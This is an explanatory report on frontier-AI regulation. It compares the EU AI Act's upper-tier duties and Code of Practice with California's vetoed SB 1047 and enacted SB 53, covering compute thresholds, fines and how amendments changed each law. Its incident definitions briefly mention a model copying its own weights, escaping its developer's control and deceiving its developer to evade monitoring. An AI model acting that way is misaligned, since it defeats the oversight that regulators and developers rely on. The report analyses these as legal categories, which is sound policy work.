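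To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and may not charge for access. A model does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires a separate licence once a product reaches a certain number of users.

The upper-tier duties demand more than publishing a plan and following it. Article 55, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers to evaluate their models under standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. A company that does no testing therefore breaks the law, which it would not have done under Biden's order.

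The Act's definition of harm is also wider than the usual American one, which counts deaths and dollars of damage. A systemic risk is one specific to the most capable models that has a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of casualties. This leaves fewer gaps, but a company reading only the Act would struggle to tell which risks to test for.

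The duties apply to models on the EU market, a term the Commission also reads broadly. It counts a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service the company sells. It is less clear whether the duties cover a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research, because the Act's definition excludes models in research and development before they reach the market.

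### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out steps for meeting these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, and the safety and security chapter is for those in the upper tier.

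Under the safety chapter, a company first writes a framework that explains how it will assess and limit systemic risks. For each model it then identifies the risks, which must include weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. It analyses each risk, partly by testing the model, and compares the results with limits that it set in advance. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards or holds the model back. Before release it sends the AI Office a full report on the model. The AI Office also gets the full framework, but the public gets at most summaries of the two documents, so the EU's upper tier relies more on a regulator than on outsiders to read them.

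The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, whereas Article 55 of the Act requires only that companies report them without undue delay. A first report is due within two days if a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Commission reads "serious incident" as covering a model that copies its own weights elsewhere, even if nobody is hurt, which is the event that Lakeland's law did not cover.

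Some of the Code's steps are open to interpretation. Commitment 8 requires companies to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the Code, is a full report on what this means and ends with a checklist.

A company that does not sign the Code has to show compliance another way, such as by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonised European standards will do that, and the Code is meant to fill in until they exist.

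Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* uses Anthropic's Mythos as its example. The article notes that the EU's guidance recommends, among other measures, staged access like that Anthropic gave its vetted partners. Anthropic restricted access voluntarily, but under the Act such a restriction can help a company meet an ongoing legal duty.

### Fines and enforcement since August 2026

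The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing an information request, wherever the company is based.

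The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum of €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €40 million, 3 per cent would be €1.2 million, but the maximum is €15 million, more than a third of its turnover. The Commission weighs the circumstances of each case and can set a fine below the maximum. Still, the Act's scope test ignores company size, and the penalty could be largest relative to turnover for the smallest companies it covers.

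Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The later date covers such a model throughout its life, and the Commission does not treat further training by the same developer as creating a new model. A company that keeps improving a base model from early 2025 therefore appears to keep the 2027 deadline, while a competitor that started afresh in September 2025 does not get it.

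So far the European Commission has enforced the AI Act mostly by asking companies questions. It calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. In late August it asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, for information about safety and security, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These requests do not imply a breach, and in October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not named the companies. That month Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the new powers. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can also lodge a complaint against its provider, through a channel that the Commission opened two days before the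 powers took effect (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

### The dispute over 10^25

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the upper threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The threshold reflected the technology of 2023, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months.

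Epoch AI counted 33 models above the threshold in 2025 but about 18 in May 2026, probably because it treated uncertain estimates differently. The Commission will know more than outsiders if companies notify it as required, but it has not published a total.

Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art, which the law firm Pinsent Masons describes as a statutory duty. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a piece of secondary law that the Parliament or the Council can block. Its Joint Research Centre had done some of the groundwork by October 2025, when it published six studies on regulating general-purpose models. According to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), they covered the compute thresholds and the use of a model's reach as a criterion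 for systemic risk.

Whether to raise or lower the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Article 51 is less obvious than the calls for an update suggest. The article gives two examples of developments that might require a change, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and they can call for opposite changes. Cheaper hardware lets more companies reach 10^25 FLOP, so a law meant to cover only the leaders would have to raise the threshold. Better algorithms mean that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 can do much more than one trained with the same amount in 2023, so a law concerned with a fixed level of danger would have to lower it.

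The Act's definitions favour raising the compute threshold. They define high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models, and the Commission has said that this level changes over time. On that reading, a threshold that covers models well behind the frontier no longer serves its purpose. It also creates work, because each such model needs a notice and each company seeking an exemption needs a reasoned decision. The Commission could keep the current threshold and grant exemptions freely, but it would then have to decide dozens of individual cases instead of adopting one delegated act, and companies would still have to meet the duties until their cases were decided.

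The case against raising the threshold is about safety. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen does not become harmless when a better model comes out, and a higher threshold would remove the upper-tier duties from every model it no longer covered. The Commission could still designate such a model under Annex XIII, but it would have to find the model first, whereas the present threshold requires the company to notify it. Companies already training models would also want notice of any change. A higher threshold looks consistent with the Act's wording, but the change would be safer if the Commission had shown that it can designate models quickly, and it has no public record of doing so.

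The EU could have settled the question in legislation with the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, but did not. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment to December 2027, and for AI safety components in products to August 2028. It also banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, and gave the AI Office more of the enforcement work, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* describes. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission's online text of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed. Articles 51 and 52 are unmarked, and the 10^25 threshold was still there in late November 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 as the indicative threshold at the end of July.

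Raising the upper-tier threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would remove models from that tier and raise the fallback threshold for modifiers who cannot learn the original model's compute from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer of an openly licensed model at 4 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer have testing and incident duties and would gain the open-source exemption from documentation, moving from the longest set of duties in the Act to the shortest. The 10^23 threshold would not change, because it exists only in the Commission's guidelines, which the Commission can revise without a delegated act.

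## California's vetoed bill, SB 1047

In August 2024, a month after the EU published its AI Act, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had introduced it in February with the backing of three advocacy groups. FastDemocracy's page on the bill gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

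### The scope tests

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a "covered model" to have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the figure from Biden's 2023 order, and required that compute to have cost more than $100 million. The developer would calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud compute at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips or had negotiated a discount could not use its own lower costs to avoid the law.

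Under a separate test, a company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Under the EU's later one-third rule, the threshold for an original model trained with 10^27 FLOP would be 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, eleven times California's.

The bill was meant to keep the original developer responsible for modified copies, called "covered model derivatives", below the fine-tuning threshold. But the final text attached the $10 million condition to fine-tuned derivatives as well. Under a literal reading, a copy stripped of its safeguards for a few hundred dollars was neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. This looks like a drafting slip, because Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the $10 million figure as protection for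 people who fine-tune models, not for the original developers. The slip mattered less than it might have, because a developer's testing plan still had to assess the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning of any size.

### Cheaper chips and the cost condition

The compute condition is fixed in operations and the cost condition in dollars, so which one is stricter depends on the price of compute. Suppose a cloud provider rents out a chip that performs 10^15 useful operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. At $3.60 an hour, 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the two conditions coincide. The table shows what happens at other prices if the thresholds stay the same.

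| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Smallest training run covered | Cost of 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Smallest fine-tuning run covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7.20 | $200 million | 10^26 FLOP | $60 million | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $3.60 | $100 million | 10^26 FLOP | $30 million | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $1.80 | $50 million | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $15 million | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $0.90 | $25 million | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | $7.5 million | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |

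When the price is below $3.60 an hour, the cost condition alone determines which training runs the bill covers, and each further fall in price raises the effective compute threshold. The bill would also have raised both dollar figures with inflation from 2026.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the cost condition is for. It works well for sparing companies with small budgets but poorly for tracking danger, because $90 million buys a stronger model each year and the bill would have continued to exempt training runs at that cost.

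The cost condition also made coverage less certain. Developers would have had to assess the market price of compute themselves, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $94 million at $3.40 a chip-hour but $106 million at $3.80. Two companies could make reasonable estimates for identical runs and reach opposite conclusions about whether the bill covered them.

### The power to change the thresholds after 2026

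Published accounts disagree about whether the final bill let anyone update its thresholds. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, wrote that, apart from the inflation adjustment, updating was "notably absent". The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech reported that the state's Government Operations Agency could adjust the compute threshold after 1 January 2027.

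The bill's text supports the law firm, and in fact made updating compulsory. The agency "shall" issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after, to update the compute thresholds for both initial training and fine-tuning. The agency had to consider the compute used for models already identified as dangerous, similar thresholds in federal rules, and the views of industry, academics, open-source developers and government bodies. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations. If the agency missed the first deadline, the 2024 figures would stay in force until it acted.

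A likely source of the confusion is an earlier draft that gave the power to a new body, the Frontier Model Division. The August amendments abolished the division, and Calvin's overview lists the power among the duties that moved to the agency.

The agency could not change the $100 million and $10 million conditions or replace compute with another measure. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) reports that critics complained the bill had no way to bring in other metrics, and they were right on that narrower point.

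The fixed dollar figures also weakened the agency's power to raise or lower the compute threshold. At $3.60 a chip-hour or less, any run that costs more than $100 million already exceeds 10^26 FLOP, so lowering the threshold to the EU's 10^25 would not add any models, though raising it to 10^27 would still remove some. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis, noted that the legislature might have to change the cost condition itself if 10^26 FLOP came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved dangerous.

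### Duties before training, before release and every year

SB 1047 required a developer, before starting to train a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse and to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's version of a safety framework. The protocol had to set out a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect, for example, trade secrets and public safety, and show the full text to the state's Attorney General on request.

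The next duties applied before the developer used the model for anything beyond training and evaluation, so they covered internal use as well as public release. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited both use and release.

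"Reasonable care" is the usual standard in negligence law. A court would have looked at the quality of the company's protocol, how closely the company followed it, how thoroughly it investigated risks, and how its protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The last factor would have raised the standard as the leading laboratories improved, but a weak protocol would have compared well if theirs were all weak too.

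From 2026, the bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, with the first due within 30 days of a model's first use or release. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request and the theft or escape of its weights, but only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

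The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters, defined as in Biden's order, to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the resources those customers were using. It would have protected employees of covered developers who reported dangers to the state, including dangers from models below the thresholds.

### Critical harm and the cost of a violation

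The bill defined critical harm through four kinds of outcome:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it, such as one involving intent or gross negligence;
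- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill gave no number for "mass casualties", so the damage figure was the only precise part of the definition. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm to which the developer's model had not materially contributed.

The largest fines depended on the cost of the compute used to train the model, at market prices when the training took place. The maximum was 10 per cent for a first violation and 30 per cent for each later one. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is $10 million and then $30 million, so three violations could cost up to $70 million. (A covered model had to cost slightly more than $100 million, so these were close to the smallest maximum fines for a newly trained model.)

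Such a fine required harm to people or property, a theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that never wrote a protocol would not have owed the fine if none of these resulted, but the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order compliance.

The fines were small compared with the harms the bill was meant to prevent. If a model had caused $500 million of damage, the maximum fine for a first violation on a $100 million training run would have been 2 per cent of the loss. The Attorney General could also have sought monetary and punitive damages, which could have been far larger. Cheaper compute would also have reduced the maximum fine. A run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP costs $200 million at $3.60 a chip-hour and $100 million at $1.80, so the maximum fine for the same model would have halved.

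### How amendments changed the bill

The California Legislature amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024. The table compares the March version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarised it, with the version the Assembly committee proposed in June and the final text.

| | March | June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope test for new models | More than 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance on common benchmarks | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million | Same as June |
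| Exemption from most duties | For a developer that could rule out hazardous capabilities before training | None | None |
| Outside audits | Only as appropriate | Required from 2028 | Required every year from 2026 |
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division | The Division, under a five-member board | Existing agency, with a nine-member board |
| Basis of the main fine | Development cost, excluding labour | Same as March | Compute cost, and only after harm or an imminent threat |

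The change from "or" to "and" in June narrowed the scope most. Wiener explained in Transformer's *Wiener*, "We're not looking to cover startups". The blogger thezvi wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the change severely weakened the bill. A small team that matched frontier performance with a fraction of the compute, as Magic later matched DeepSeek, could have had duties under the March test but had none under the June test.

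The AI Alliance objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the bill did not specify which benchmarks counted for the March test. The test also required developers to decide before training whether a model qualified for the exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a company could not test a model that did not yet exist. A threshold in FLOP and dollars avoids that problem but misses efficient models.

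In August, Wiener replaced the requirement of "reasonable assurance" of safety with one of reasonable care and removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications. He also required developers to record specific tests before release, rather than before training, as in the earlier draft. According to Fortune (2024), Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms.

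Some amendments made the bill stricter. The June changes abolished the exemption, made audits compulsory and closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model to other hardware and treat the copy as an exempt derivative. The August changes would have required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports instead of sending them only to the state.

### Objections from start-ups and open-model developers

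Y Combinator, a start-up investor, organised a letter opposing the bill with more than 140 companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Wiener (2024) replied to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, arguing that only laboratories spending over $100 million on a model would have duties. He added that the leading laboratories had already promised the White House they would do the testing the bill required.

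Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter dated 2 August, argued that start-ups routinely exceed $100 million in training costs, and cited how much investors had given them. But the bill counted only the cost of compute for a single model, and a company that raises $150 million spends it on salaries, data and several models. The firm also expected the thresholds to cover many more companies as computing improved. The $100 million cost condition works against that, because a start-up would have crossed it only by spending more.

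The letter's argument about fine-tuning was stronger, because the draft at that date had a compute threshold for fine-tuning but no cost condition. The August amendments added the $10 million figure and barred any agency from changing it. An interview published by a16z also raised the question of whether training costs include data, salaries or earlier runs. The final text counted only compute, which excluded data and salaries, but it did not settle which earlier runs belong to a model.

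The AI Alliance pointed out that developers of open models cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener replied that he had never intended to require this, and the June amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

It was harder to decide how far developers should be responsible for what others did with their models. The Assembly committee noted that, according to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, while GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures. Yet the original developer would answer for the safety of copies with up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP of extra training, and the committee doubted that anyone could guarantee their safety. The final text eased this duty by asking for reasonable care and requiring that the developer's model had materially contributed to the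 harm. But a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it if something goes wrong, whereas an open release is permanent. The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk would therefore have burdened open developers more, despite Wiener's assurance that the bill did nothing to stifle them. That burden would have fallen on the few companies that can spend over $100 million on a model and still publish its weights, not on hobbyists.

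The two sides also disagreed about whether companies could avoid the bill by leaving California. Wiener argued that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, and his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) repeated the point to Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who opposed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz answered that the text contained no such condition. The final version still had none, so courts would have had to decide how far the law reached.

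### The governor's veto

Newsom (2024) gave the bill's size threshold as his main reason for the veto. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk environments, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

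The governor's point about smaller models is a fair criticism of the final text, under which the agency could not regulate a cheap model, however dangerous it was. The March version would have covered a small general-purpose model that matched the large ones on benchmarks, though probably not a specialised model for designing toxins. The amendment that reassured start-ups therefore made the bill more vulnerable to his main objection.

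Newsom's argument about the setting of use is weaker for the harms that the bill addressed. Whether a bank uses a model to assess loans matters a great deal for discrimination, but it has little bearing on whether the same model could help somebody make a pathogen. The model keeps that ability in every setting, including an ordinary chatbot, so a law against such harms has good reason to require tests before release. The two objections would also change the bill in opposite ways, since meeting the first would mean covering more models and meeting the second would mean exempting many uses of large ones. Wiener complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

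Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI systems were developing and that could keep pace with the technology. The bill's yearly updates partly met the need to keep pace, but his veto message did not mention them. A year later he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53.

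## California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reuses SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP but requires much less of developers that cross it. They must publish information about their models, and the largest must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model, set a standard of care or require developers to be able to shut a model down. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8 on 13 September 2025. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, California was the first state to enact a statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety.

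### Two tiers of developer

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on its main training run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning crosses the threshold. A company that intends to exceed 10^26 becomes a frontier developer on the day training starts.

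A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner, so a large company cannot avoid the upper tier by training its models in a small subsidiary. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing laboratory that earns $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 stays in the lower tier until January 2028.

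| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Basic facts only | Basic facts, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
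| Make no materially false or misleading statements | About catastrophic risk | About catastrophic risk or compliance with its own framework |
| Protect whistleblowers | No retaliation, and notice of their rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates |
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes, with a review every year |
| Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
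| Pay fines under the act | No | Up to $1 million per violation |

The lower tier's transparency report contains seven basic facts: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. None of these concerns danger, so a start-up could complete the report without mentioning whether it had tested the model for help with weapons.

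SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and concealed an incident would break the law but owe no fine under it. The whistleblower rules, however, let an employee sue any frontier developer, and a court can order the company to stop retaliating. These rules protect only employees whose work includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, though other employees keep their rights under general state law. The Attorney General might be able to pursue a small developer under another statute, since SB 53 leaves other laws in force, but this is untested.

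Unlike SB 1047 and the EU's guidelines, SB 53 has no separate compute threshold for fine-tuning. On the most natural reading, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 FLOP itself. A company that strips the safeguards from an openly available frontier model therefore has no duties under SB 53, and the original developer must publish transparency reports only for versions it releases. The compute threshold also excludes distilled models, and the requirement that a model be general-purpose excludes specialised biology models, however much compute they use.

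### The harms that the law covers

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The third would fill the gap in Lakeland's law, but only for an escape that could cause harm on that scale.

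The words "no meaningful human oversight" narrow the definition considerably. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the attack has human oversight, so the risk of it falls outside the definition even if the damage could reach $2 billion. The law also excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere, harm from lawful federal activity, and any fall in the value of shares.

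This definition sets the limits of the upper tier's framework, the risk summaries in its transparency reports and its quarterly summaries of internal use. It also affects incident reports. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
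- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

SB 53 does not require a developer to report the theft of its model weights unless someone is hurt, even if the thief is a foreign intelligence service. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should submit a first report within five days of such a theft. SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines "critical safety incident" to include theft that causes loss of property, but the law uses a narrower definition of the same term for what companies must report to the state.

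### A testing duty that each developer writes

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, its security for unreleased weights and the risks of using its models internally. The law sets no tests itself, so a company's testing duties are the ones it commits to in its framework. The company must comply with the framework, and the Attorney General can seek a fine if it does not.

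Suppose Alder, the company from the Lakeland example, promises in its framework to have outside biologists test every model for help with pathogens, and to hold back any model that scores above a stated level. Birch, a rival of the same size, promises to assess biological risk "where appropriate". Both then release a model without testing by outside biologists. Alder has broken its framework and faces a fine of up to $1 million. Birch probably has not broken its own, and its transparency report only has to summarise the assessments it did carry out.

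A company's lawyers would therefore have good reason to keep the framework vague. A framework that omitted one of the ten subjects would break the law, and the Attorney General could argue that an empty paragraph on a subject counts as an omission. Publication also lets journalists, customers and competitors compare Alder's promises with Birch's. But in November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, still listed how much detail a framework needs among the choices California had to make.

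A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law does not require advance notice, so a company that dropped a test on 1 March and released a model on 10 March would have until 31 March to publish the change. The Attorney General might argue that the old version stayed binding until the company published the change, and the law's text does not settle this.

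Anthropic supported the bill, arguing in a letter to the legislature that without it companies might face growing pressure to scale back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. SB 53 prevents a large developer from having no framework or ignoring the one it has. It does much less to stop companies from gradually weakening their promises, because it sets no minimum for them.

The case for this design is that developers have most of the expertise, and test methods change so fast that a test written into a statute in 2025 might have been useless by 2026. Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims. The EU does not name the tests either, but its AI Office can evaluate models itself, whereas California gave no agency that job. The bill at one stage included outside audits to check companies'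 claims, but they were removed in the last weeks before it passed.

### Two rounds of amendments

Two analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, both titled *SB 53* (2025), record most of the bargaining over the bill. The July analysis sets out amendments that Wiener had accepted. The analysis for the 11 September hearing lists how later changes narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

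| | Early July | After the July amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers above 10^26 FLOP | Those with revenue above $100 million | Those with revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates |
| Duties of other developers above 10^26 FLOP | Not applicable | None | The lower tier |
| Models covered | All of the company's general-purpose models, unless its protocol justifies leaving some out | Same | Only models above 10^26 FLOP |
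| Deaths or serious injuries in the definition of harm | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Outside audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Who can change the scope | The Attorney General, by regulation | Same | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
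| Maximum fine | Left blank | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on intent and danger | $1 million |

In its July analysis, the committee justified the $100 million revenue test by citing the doubts of Bommasani and colleagues about relying on compute alone, and took the figure from a proposal by Anthropic. But Bommasani and colleagues had also advised against tests of company size, and adding a revenue condition does not bring in dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold.

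The September amendments raised the revenue figure to $500 million and turned it from a condition of coverage into the boundary between two tiers. This added light duties for the smallest companies and removed heavy ones for those in the middle. A developer with a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model and $40 million of revenue had no duties under the July amendments but has the lower tier's duties under the final law. A developer with the same model and $300 million of revenue would have had to publish a safety protocol and undergo audits under the July amendments, but now has only the lower tier's duties.

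The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, again citing DeepSeek. Their objection is sound for the framework and fines, which depend on revenue, but overstated for incident reports, which small developers must also file. Taken literally, their argument would extend the full duties to many more companies, which trade groups do not usually seek.

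Under the July text, a company that crossed the compute threshold with one model also had duties for its other general-purpose models, unless it explained in its protocol why a model posed no material catastrophic risk. The September amendments limited the duties to models that are themselves above 10^26 FLOP. If a large developer now uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to build a model as capable as one above the threshold, it does not have to publish a transparency report for that model or report its incidents, though the law encourages voluntary incident reporting.

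The loss of the Attorney General's power made this exclusion harder to correct. The committee acknowledged in both analyses that compute may become a worse guide to danger. In July it would have let the Attorney General redefine which companies the bill covered from 2027, using capabilities or financial measures instead of compute if necessary. The Attorney General still could not have added companies with few resources or those well behind the frontier. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can recommend any of these changes, but the compute and revenue figures stay in force until the legislature passes another bill.

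The July amendments would have required yearly audits starting in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Auditors would have checked whether the company had followed its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. The second check would have caught vague wording such as Birch's "where appropriate". The amendments would also have required developers to describe their procedures "in specific detail", a phrase missing from the final law.

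The September amendments removed the audits, moved assessments of internal use from public websites to confidential summaries, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. The committee pointed out that this last change left outside testers and auditors unprotected. Each change reduced what outsiders could learn, so enforcing the duty to follow a framework depends on a small group of the company's own employees revealing a breach. The Attorney General can still investigate a suspected breach but has fewer ways to learn of one.

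Under the July amendments, a theft of model weights counted as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone was hurt, and so did a loss of control that damaged property. Developers also had to report when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds. A company would have had to tell the state within 15 days that its new model could, for example, help novices make a pathogen, even if the model was months from release. Under the final law, the state may learn this from a quarterly summary, and the public learns it only at release, if at all.

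The committee added the 24-hour reporting deadline in July, partly because New York's bill required reports within 72 hours. The September amendments kept that deadline but narrowed the list of incidents that must be reported.

The July version of SB 53 set three levels of fines. The lowest, for an unintentional violation that endangered nobody, such as a late report, was at most $10,000, and a first offender who corrected the violation within 30 days paid nothing. The highest, for a knowing violation that created a risk of death or catastrophe, was up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $10 million after that. The final law replaced these levels with a single maximum of $1 million, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

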